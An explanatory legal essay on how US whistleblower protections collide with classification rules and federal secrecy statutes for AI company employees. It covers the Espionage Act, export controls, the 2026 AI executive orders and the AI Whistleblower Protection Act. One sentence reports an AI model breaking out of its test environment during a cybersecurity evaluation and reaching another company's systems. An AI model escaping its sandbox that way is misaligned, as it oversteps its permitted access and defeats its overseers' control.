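# AI whistleblower protection and national security secrecy: how laws treat classified information and disclosures barred by federal criminal law

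## What whistleblower law protects and what secrecy law forbids

Whistleblower law bars employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Secrecy law punishes people who disclose certain kinds of information, above all classified information, which the government controls and has ordered kept secret to protect national security. Most American workers who report a problem at work never encounter a classified document, but people who build advanced AI increasingly may, because the United States government now measures some of the most dangerous abilities of AI models in secret.

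Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes her employer is about to release a dangerous model. She has seen some of the worrying behaviour herself in the company's ordinary tests, but her best evidence is a classified test result. A government agency measured the model's hacking ability and found it far above the level at which the agency treats a model as a security concern. The agency shared the result with a few people at the company, including her, and she thinks her managers are ignoring it.

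### The employer and the prosecutor

If the engineer speaks up, her employer might fire her and federal prosecutors might charge her. Different laws govern these two risks, and being protected from one does not protect her from the other.

Anti-retaliation laws give workers a right against their employer. They define a protected disclosure, which is a report the employer may not punish a worker for making, and usually specify what workers may report and to whom. A worker fired for such a report can file a complaint or a lawsuit and may win her job back or receive back pay. Criminal liability under secrecy laws depends mainly on what the information was, who received it and what the person who disclosed it knew. Wanting to warn the public is no defence to the offences that leakers usually face.

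A protected disclosure can therefore be a crime. Imagine a statute that protects any report of an AI danger to Congress, with no mention of secrets. The engineer emails the classified result to a congressional aide who has no right to receive it. On the statute's plain words the company may not fire her. Prosecutors may still charge her, since a right to reinstatement does not bind them, and she could in principle win her employment case from prison. Her victory might be hollow even without a prosecution: the government can withdraw her access to classified information, and an order against the company does not restore it. (A court might also read an unwritten exception for classified material into such a statute. Drafters who want to avoid that guesswork write the exception down.)

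The reverse case, in which a disclosure is not a crime but can still get the worker fired, is probably more common. Suppose the engineer leaves out the classified result and tells a reporter only what she saw in the company's own tests. She has disclosed no classified information, but in most of the United States a private employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. Many whistleblower statutes protect reports to regulators or Congress but not to the press. Some cover only reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model may break no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, aims to close part of this gap.

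Immunity differs from both of these because it shields a person from criminal or civil liability for a disclosure. It does not by itself protect her job, just as anti-retaliation protection does not by itself protect her from indictment. Public discussion often uses "protected" for both, and an employee who confuses them could make a serious mistake.

### Who can classify information

The engineer's company cannot classify anything. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other designated officials, and government officials with a written delegation can do so. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the classification system, publishes the order as *Classified National Security Information* (2009). ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort”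 for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirmed in August that the order is still in force.

An official may classify information only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
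4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage sets the level. Plain "damage" makes information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and exceptionally grave damage makes it Top Secret.

For AI companies, the second condition matters most. When a company tests its own model, on its own computers and for its own purposes, the government ordinarily neither owns nor controls the result, so the result is not classified information, even if it is alarming or the company marks it "secret". The result can be classified if the company runs the test for an agency. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Nuclear weapon information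 follows a separate rule. Much of it is Restricted Data, which is secret by statute from the moment anyone creates it.

Paraphrasing a classified result does not declassify it. Under the order, anyone who summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, so the engineer's memo about the agency's finding would be classified too. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the order's standards. A leak does not automatically declassify information, so if a newspaper printed the finding, the engineer still could not assume that she was free to confirm it.

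Under the order, agencies must normally mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not, and should put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum where practicable. If the report is properly marked, she can tell which parts of her warning she could give without revealing classified information, although other confidentiality duties may still cover those parts.

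The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, but this does not permit anyone to disclose information that was wrongly classified. Instead, any authorised holder of the information, including one outside the agency, may bring a formal challenge. Agencies must provide an impartial review, ensure that challengers suffer no retribution, and tell them of their right to appeal to an interagency panel. The process is slow. In August 2026, ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting before that panel, on a docket that also includes requests from the public, and more than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline. A challenge will therefore do little for an engineer whose main worry is next month's release, and even a successful one would settle only whether the information should be secret.

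### Clearances and confidentiality agreements

A security clearance is a government decision, normally made after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information. A clearance is only "the first of three requirements" for access, according to a government briefing booklet quoted in The Black Vault's *Classified Information Agreements*. The other two are a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning the person requires the specific information for an authorised government purpose.

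The need-to-know requirement sharply limits who the engineer can talk to. A colleague with the same clearance who works on something else may not be entitled to hear the agency's finding. The company's head of safety isn't entitled to hear it either without a clearance. A cleared recipient is a person or office legally entitled to receive the particular information. An AI company may have only a handful of them, including managers she wants to complain about.

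The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) prescribes the agreement she signs with the government, *Standard Form 312* (2013). Everyone with access to classified information must sign it, which meant nearly 5 million people when the form was revised in 2013, according to FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. The signer's duties continue after her job and clearance end, until the government releases her in writing. The form also includes a warning that disclosure may violate criminal law. Paragraph 10, added in 2013, preserves existing statutory rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general (an official who receives complaints and investigates wrongdoing inside a government agency) and use other whistleblower protections.

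Her confidentiality agreement with the company is a private contract. It covers the company's secrets, and the company can waive it or choose not to enforce it. If she breaks it, the usual consequences are dismissal and a civil lawsuit, although taking trade secrets can also be a federal crime. The company cannot release her from the government's form. Even if her chief executive invited all staff to speak freely about safety, her duties over the classified result would stay the same.

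### How classified material reaches AI companies

The most direct source is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results. The order also sets up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

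The White House said it had finished the framework by the early August deadline, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the benchmarking process and the threshold are classified, while the order does not designate the framework itself as classified. If the framework is still unclassified, an employee who leaked it might break a nondisclosure agreement without disclosing classified information. Leaking the threshold would put the employee in far more serious legal trouble. One engineer can therefore handle classified findings, unclassified government papers and the company's own test data in the same review, each under different rules.

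Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models. During the review period, it limits employees' access to a model, and it requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who opens the model. Those logs would presumably give a leak investigation a short list of suspects. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at an August White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. In September, OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted its Astra model. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither side has to publish results or say who took part.

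The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and its legal basis on 1 September, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

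Three days after the executive order, the President signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military, the intelligence agencies and others with national security work. It called for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. Agencies had until early October to form partnerships with willing AI companies and to submit standard methods for testing AI, "at appropriate classification levels". All these deadlines have passed, and the memorandum does not require agencies to announce that they met them. The partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, jointly attacking models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming) and helping to vet staff. Each of these activities could expose company employees who have never worked for the government to classified information. Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions whistleblowers.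 The order does require "insider-risk" protections when the government receives a model, and a company could meet that requirement by watching its own staff more closely.

Government testing of AI models is older than both documents, and until this year much of it was published by a civilian office in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Earlier agreements gave its parent institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, White House officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November it was still not publishing and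 had no permanent leader, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An assessment is not classified merely because it is unpublished, but employees now have no new public assessments from the center to cite in place of secret ones.

Defence and intelligence contracts are the remaining route. A company that adapts a model for classified work needs cleared employees, and those employees learn how the model behaves in settings they cannot describe to colleagues. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the memorandum's policies will probably become contract terms (*National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, 2026). The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with those policies. Many readers took this to be aimed at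 Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, though the NSA reportedly kept its access to the company's Claude Mythos model under a limited waiver (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Five ways to write the boundary

A legislature that wants to protect an engineer's warning without letting her give a classified result to anyone she likes has to define that limit in the statute. Existing laws use five devices to do this, sometimes several at once. Some of these are carve-outs, which exclude secret information, or information the law bars from disclosure, from a whistleblower law's protection.

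- A *lawful-act condition* is a carve-out that protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure and does not mention classified information, so that the engineer's protection depends on what other laws forbid.
- A *content exclusion* is a carve-out that removes protection because of the kind of information she disclosed.
- A *channel condition* protects a disclosure of secret information only when it goes to listed recipients, such as an inspector general.
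- A *savings clause* provides that nothing in the whistleblower law authorises a disclosure that another law forbids.
- A *deeming clause* treats a disclosure made through a set channel as complying with secrecy rules, and so reaches past the employer to the question of whether she broke those rules at all.

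## The federal crimes that a disclosure about AI could commit

A lawful-act condition or a savings clause is only as wide as the criminal law behind it, and that law is scattered. Congress has never made every leak of classified information a crime. It came close in 2000, when President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have done so. Prosecutors instead choose from statutes that Congress passed over a century for quite different purposes, from catching spies to protecting companies against thieves. For the statutes on classified material alone, the Congressional Research Service's *Rules and Statutes Relevant to Safeguarding Classified Materials* gives maximum penalties that run from one year in prison to death. The death penalty is for people who help foreign governments or wartime enemies. An AI employee with a warning to give is more likely to run into one of these:

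| Law | Information covered | State of mind | Who can commit it | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. 793(d) and (e) | Documents and information relating to the national defence | Wilful; for information outside a document or object, also reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Anyone | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Classified information on codes, ciphers and communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful | Anyone | 10 years |
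| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Classified documents | Knowing removal, with intent to keep them at an unauthorised place | Federal officials, employees, contractors and consultants | 5 years |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will have that use | Anyone | Life with intent, otherwise 10 years |
| 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Restricted Data | Knowing | Present and former federal staff, contractors, nuclear licensees and their employees | None (fine of up to $12,500) |
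| 35 U.S.C. 186 | Inventions under a secrecy order | Wilful, with knowledge of the order | Anyone | 2 years |
| Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4819 | Controlled technology and software | Wilful | Anyone | 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Business secrets in government hands | None stated | Mainly federal employees | 1 year |
| 18 U.S.C. 1832 | Trade secrets | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | Anyone | 10 years |
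| 18 U.S.C. 1030 | Information from a computer the person had no right to enter | Intentional access | Anyone | 1 year for the basic offence, 5 or 10 for graver forms |

### Defence secrets and classified documents

The Espionage Act's main provision on leaks, Section 793 (*Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*), covers material "relating to the national defense". The Act dates from 1917, before the modern classification system, and the provision never uses the word "classified". The Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Lower courts have since narrowed the provision's reach, generally requiring prosecutors to show that the government held the information closely and that its release could do damage. A classification marking is strong evidence on both points, but it is not strictly necessary, and a defendant can dispute it.

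If the engineer hands a reporter the agency's written assessment of her company's model, prosecutors must prove that she acted wilfully, which courts usually take to mean that she knew she was breaking the law. If she instead describes the assessment over the phone, they must also prove she had reason to believe that the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. That would be easy to prove if the assessment found that the model can break into well-defended networks.

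Under Section 793, an employee who lawfully holds the assessment faces the same penalty of up to ten years in prison if, through gross negligence, she allows it to leave its proper place. The same penalty applies if she learns that a colleague has pasted it into the company's chat tool and fails to report this promptly.

Section 798 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers a narrower subject, classified information about codes, ciphers and the interception of communications, but prosecutors need not show that telling an unauthorised person could do any harm. It would clearly cover an employee who told a reporter that an intelligence agency was using the company's model to break a foreign government's cipher. The section exempts information that a person gives to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand", so the exemption does not cover an unsolicited email to the committee's staff.

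Section 1924 covers removing classified documents, even if nobody else reads them. An engineer on a defence contract who copies classified test logs to her home laptop to keep as evidence could commit this offence before she has warned anybody. Prosecutors treat contractors' employees as covered, and in 2016 they charged Harold Martin, who worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, partly under this section. The section probably doesn't cover an employee who received an assessment through the voluntary framework and whose company has no government contract. Under the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (2023), giving documents to Congress is not an offence, but that exemption applies only to section 1924 and is no defence to a charge under section 793.

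### When the government can make a private idea secret

Handing a company's private research to an agency doesn't obviously give the government the ownership or control it needs to classify the research under the executive order. The order defines control as an originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, and a company that sends the NSA a copy of its research is still the originator. The government may classify the agency's own analysis of that research, because the government produced it.

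Information can be Restricted Data whether or not the government owns it. The statutory definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Born secret*, covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category.

The Energy Department has a more cautious procedure. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to determine personally, in writing, whether information that private persons generate without a government contract is Restricted Data. One of those rules, *Can information generated by private entities*, then requires the department to announce the decision in the Federal Register, though the notice need not reveal any details.

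An AI company's own testers, with no government contract, might get a model to produce a workable detail of a nuclear weapon. Under the statute's wording, that output may be secret from the moment it is produced, even though no official has seen it. If an engineer sends it to a journalist to show how weak the model's safeguards are, prosecutors could turn to section 2274. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* covers people who hold the data "lawfully or unlawfully" and disclose it to any person. Wanting to expose bad safeguards is not an intent to injure the United States, so the engineer could not face life imprisonment, but a jury could still find she had reason to believe that someone would use a weapon design to do harm.

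Section 2277, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, drops any question of harm and carries only a fine. It would reach her if her company were a contractor of any federal agency, provided she knew or had reason to believe that the output was Restricted Data and that the journalist had no authority to receive it. (A few laws authorise disclosing such data to named recipients.)

The courts have never settled how far the government can go in suppressing private nuclear information. In 1979 the government won an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The reporter had pieced the article together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar material.

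Disclosing an invention that is under a secrecy order can also be a federal crime, but an order is possible only if someone has applied for a patent. Under 35 U.S.C. 181, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the Office can renew it. A lab that applied for a patent on a new AI-designed code-breaking method could receive an order, and section 186 would then bind every employee who knew of the order. Many AI companies, however, prefer to keep their methods as trade secrets rather than apply for patents.

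Cryptographers faced these powers long before AI companies did. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then lifted it within months, after an outcry. The House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) treated invention secrecy, public cryptography and Restricted Data as parts of one problem.

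### Export controls and the June 2026 order

Export law can apply to private AI research even if the research isn't classified. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

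On 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) recounts that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours. The government said it was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that it thought could produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic thought the flaw was narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed were minor. While the order stood, the company's foreign researchers could not use the models to check who was right.

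The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security noted that Commerce had sent such letters to chip exporters fairly regularly. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found its legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, yet applied to nearly all foreigners. It also treated use of a model as a "release" of the model's technology, although users see only the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the model). According to Lau and colleagues, the department restored Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations on 26 June and rescinded the controls four days later, while reserving the right to reconsider. The rescission left the letter's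 legal theory largely untested.

A whistleblower's legal risk depends on which parts of a warning count as technology. Model weights are the clearest case, and giving them to a foreign colleague without a required licence could be a crime. A working exploit that the model wrote is a less clear case, but Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers outputs needed to develop or use controlled cyber tools. A statement that the model deceived its testers is very unlikely to count, because nobody could build anything from it.

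The regulations also exclude technology that someone has published without restriction. Emailing a controlled exploit to one foreign reporter may therefore be an unlicensed export, while posting it for the whole world arguably is not. It is unclear whether an employee can rely on this exclusion when she publishes against her employer's wishes, and doing so would be risky. The exclusion exists partly because of the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech, but it did not rule out all restrictions on that code.

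### Business secrets and computer access

Section 1905 applies mainly to federal employees. Someone at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who gave a reporter a company's confidential test data could go to prison for up to a year and would lose their job. The section does not specify what the employee must know or intend, but a federal appeals court held in 1989 that the employee must at least know that the information is confidential. The section does not cover company staff unless they are on loan to an agency under a federal exchange program.

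The trade secret offence in section 1832 fits thieves better than whistleblowers, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically. In 2024 they used it to indict Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for copying files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. An engineer who shows a regulator confidential safety test results has no such intent, and a separate trade secret immunity covers some reports to officials and lawyers. She would be at greater risk of prosecution if she took the same results to a rival that had offered her a job.

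The computer access law, section 1030, is easier to break by accident. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to her, not by misusing information she was allowed to see. The engineer commits no offence under this section by downloading test results from a folder open to her team, even if company policy forbids it. If she borrows a colleague's password to open a restricted folder, she probably commits an offence, even if everything in the folder is unclassified and shows that her managers lied.

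### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, the companies said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. According to CBS News's *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA had called the AI companies' discoveries a "significant threat" three days earlier, while a joint statement from US agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

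VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked the labs to pause this line of work, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Agence France-Presse, in a story carried by the Khaleej Times as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), read the joint statement as a sign that testing continues. A request to pause is not a legal order, and the companies have not said whether any agency has classified the findings, issued a secrecy order or required an export licence. They do not treat all such work as secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES.

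Suppose an employee at one of the companies thinks the public deserves to know which algorithm is weak, and tells a reporter its name and how to attack it. Whether this disclosure is a federal crime depends largely on facts that are not public.

Section 798 looks like the obvious charge. If the government uses the algorithm, the findings arguably concern a "cryptographic system of the United States". The findings must also be classified, which under this section means an agency has "specifically designated" them for restricted distribution. That definition does not mention government ownership, so prosecutors could argue that the NSA may designate a private discovery. The employee would reply that the agency's power to classify comes from the executive order, which requires government ownership or control. This question appears untested, but the employee's argument seems stronger.

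The Espionage Act raises a similar difficulty. The findings plainly relate to national defence, but the companies made and hold them. Prosecutors would have to argue that the government's efforts to keep the matter quiet amount to holding it closely. They would have a far easier case if the employee leaked the written reply that the NSA sent the company, assuming the agency had classified it.

Export law could apply even if nothing were classified, because Commerce's control list includes systems designed to defeat cryptography and the technology for developing them. The reporter's nationality would then matter, as would whether the disclosure counted as publication. The invention secrecy law is relevant only if a company sought a patent. The trade secret offence would require an economic motive, as when the employee tips off a trader who then bets against bitcoin. Both companies have restricted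 access to the findings, so the simplest charge may be under section 1030, if the employee was outside the permitted group and bypassed the restriction.

### How courts treat a good motive

Samuel Loring Morison was a civilian analyst at a Navy intelligence centre who also worked part-time for the British publisher Jane's. In 1984 he sent *Jane's Defence Weekly* three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction, after cutting off the classification markings. Prosecutors charged him under section 793 and with theft of government property. Morison said he wanted the public to understand the Soviet naval build-up, though he was also hoping for a full-time job at Jane's. He argued that Congress had aimed the Espionage Act at spies, not people who talk to the press. The jury convicted him on all counts, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. In 1988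 the federal appeals court in Richmond upheld the convictions, holding that the statute makes no exception for leaks to the press. President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, complained to his superiors, the Defense Department's inspector general and congressional staff about a wasteful surveillance programme and warrantless spying on Americans. He later spoke to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter, and maintained that he gave her nothing classified. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies: five counts under section 793 of keeping defence documents at home, four of lying to investigators and one of obstruction. A former director of ISOO, the office that oversees classification, was ready to testify that one of the documents should never have been classified.

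Days before the trial in June 2011, prosecutors dropped all ten counts against Drake, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under section 1030, exceeding authorised use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service and criticised the government for how long the case had taken. By then Drake had lost his career. After *Van Buren*, even the misdemeanour plea looks doubtful, because he had been entitled to use the network.

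Neither outcome depended on a finding that the disclosure served the public. Morison's account of his motive was no defence, and Drake's case ended without a jury trial. In 2012 a judge ruled that a "salutary motive" was irrelevant to the Espionage Act charges against John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken to journalists. She declined to follow an earlier decision from the same court, in a case against two lobbyists, that had required proof of bad faith for spoken disclosures. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment requires a public-interest defence. For now, motive can matter only when prosecutors choose whom to charge, judges pass sentence or presidents grant pardons.

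### Whether the law should allow a public-interest defence

Supporters of a defence point out that the executive branch, which decides what is secret and whom to prosecute, may also be what the leak embarrasses. In *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014), the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler proposed a defence for people who reasonably believed that they were exposing serious illegality, error or incompetence, and who took care to limit the harm. Supporters also object that a jury can currently hear that the engineer gave a reporter a secret document, but never hear that the document showed officials approving a dangerous model against their own experts' advice.

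Opponents reply that an employee rarely knows all the relevant facts. One who thinks officials are hiding a cryptographic weakness instead of fixing it may not know that they are quietly replacing the affected systems. If she is wrong, a verdict two years later won't undo the harm from her disclosure. At trial, the government might also have to reveal more secrets to rebut her claim, and defendants could use that threat to force prosecutors to drop charges. Judge Wilkinson, who voted to uphold Morison's conviction, took the First Amendment interest in leaks seriously but doubted that judges are equipped to weigh the value of each leak against its danger.

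The objection about irreversible harm seems the strongest of these, but it applies much more to some disclosures than to others. Telling the public that a weakness exists, so that people replace vulnerable systems, is far less dangerous than publishing the method of attack. A defence that required the employee to disclose no more than her warning needed would protect her if she revealed the weakness but not if she published the method. Such a defence would not solve the problem of secret evidence at trial, and she could not be sure that a jury would accept it. Some other countries have versions of it. In Congress, the best-known bills to narrow the Espionage Act, from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ro Khanna, would mainly help journalists and others who never held a clearance, and would do much less for an insider who goes to the press.

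### Why "barred by federal criminal law" is wider than "classified"

Suppose a whistleblower law withholds protection from any disclosure that federal criminal law forbids. An engineer reports an unclassified safety test to Congress, and her company fires her. Although the case involves no government secret, the company's lawyers can now search her conduct for a crime. They might argue that she opened a folder that was off limits, or that she needed an export licence to share code from an attachment with a foreign colleague who could help her interpret it. Either argument might fail, but she would have to fight it before anyone considered whether her warning was true.

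She would also have trouble knowing in advance whether a disclosure would be a crime. Classified documents normally carry markings, but a model's output has no marking to show that it is controlled technology. Showing the same file to one colleague may be lawful and showing it to another a crime, depending on their citizenship. Under section 1832, whether she commits a crime can depend on her purpose, which her employer may describe very differently.

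Disclosing classified information is not necessarily a crime, however. An employee who only describes a classified diplomatic assessment aloud may fall outside every statute here if the assessment has no bearing on defence or codes. A whistleblower law that excluded only criminal disclosures could then protect her, while one that excluded classified information would not. Drafters who treat the two exclusions as interchangeable will exclude too much in some cases and too little in others.

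## AI whistleblower bills in Congress and California's SB 53

The leading AI whistleblower bill in Congress does not explicitly exclude classified information or disclosures that federal criminal law prohibits. It protects "any lawful act" of reporting, so the employee, her employer and eventually a court must work out which acts are lawful.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792. Its House companion is H.R. 3460. The sponsors were mainly worried about companies' secrets, not the government's. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower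 Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, presents restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the problem to solve. The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labour law, which may help explain why it reads like an ordinary employment statute.

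### What the bill protects

The bill covers two kinds of report by employees. One concerns an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. An unpatched server holding a model's weights would count, even if nobody had broken in and no law required the patch. The definition concerns the protection of the AI system itself, so it would not cover the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in other people's systems.

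She may also report an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second half addresses the open letter's complaint. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the bill, an employee who foresaw this could have warned the government without naming a law that her company was breaking. She needs only a reasonable belief, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong.

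The bill covers independent contractors as well as current and former employees. They may report to the Attorney General, "the appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any Member or committee of Congress. Within the company, they may report to a supervisor or to a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem. The bill also protects people who start, testify in or assist an official investigation. It doesn't protect reports to the press.

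An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. If she wins, she gets her job back with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She cannot waive these rights by contract, and her employer cannot enforce an agreement to go to arbitration first.

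A whistleblower must complain to the Department of Labor before she can sue. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation safety law, which allows 90 days to file. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but that limit applies to lawsuits. An engineer who waits four months before seeing a lawyer may therefore lose her claim, unless a court finds that the longer limit displaces the shorter one.

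### What "any lawful act" leaves open

The U.S. Senate bill never uses the word "classified" and mentions "national security" only once, as something that AI might endanger. It therefore covers reports of dangers to national security but has no rule for the secrets those reports may contain. Its only limit is that the employee's act must be lawful. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, has the same wording, and courts have not fully settled what it means there.

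The condition that an act be lawful stops the bill from authorising leaks. An engineer who knowingly gives a classified finding to someone not authorised to receive it usually commits a crime, so the bill would not protect her. In other cases, it is harder to decide whether the act is lawful.

An employee who only describes a classified diplomatic assessment aloud may break the executive order on classification and her nondisclosure agreement with the government without committing a crime. The bill protects her if "lawful" means "not criminal", but not if it means "in line with every legal duty". The ban on waivers suggests that a company's confidentiality agreement cannot make a report unlawful, since otherwise any employer could override the statute by contract. The government's agreement is different because an executive order backs it.

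An honest mistake raises a similar problem. The bill uses a reasonable-belief standard for whether there was a violation and whether a colleague had authority to deal with it, but not for whether the disclosure was lawful. If an employee wrongly but reasonably thinks that her supervisor has a clearance, she probably lacks the wilfulness that the Espionage Act requires, but it is unclear whether an innocent breach is also a "lawful act".

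An employee's memo might contain ten of her own observations from the company's tests and one classified figure. If the memo is treated as a single act, the figure may make all of it unlawful. If each statement counts separately, the ten observations remain protected, and she can argue that the company fired her for those. The burden of proof helps her somewhat. She has to show only that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But the company could meet that burden by showing that it would have fired her for mishandling classified information.

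She would probably also have to prove that her disclosure was lawful, because workers in retaliation cases normally have to show that their reports were protected. A Labor Department investigator or a civil jury would in effect decide whether she broke the Espionage Act. Prosecutors could use what she told the investigator or jury. If she invoked her right not to incriminate herself, a civil court could hold her silence against her.

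There are advantages to the bill not mentioning classified information. Because it protects "any lawful act", an employee who lawfully takes classified information to a cleared official keeps her protection, provided that the official is also on the bill's list. A clause excluding classified information would remove that protection. The lawfulness condition also adjusts automatically when Congress changes the criminal law. These advantages help a lawyer arguing the case afterwards, but are of little use to an engineer deciding what she may put in an email.

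### Supervisors, regulators and Members of Congress

The bill lists the people to whom an employee may report, but nothing in it ensures that secrecy law allows those people to receive classified information.

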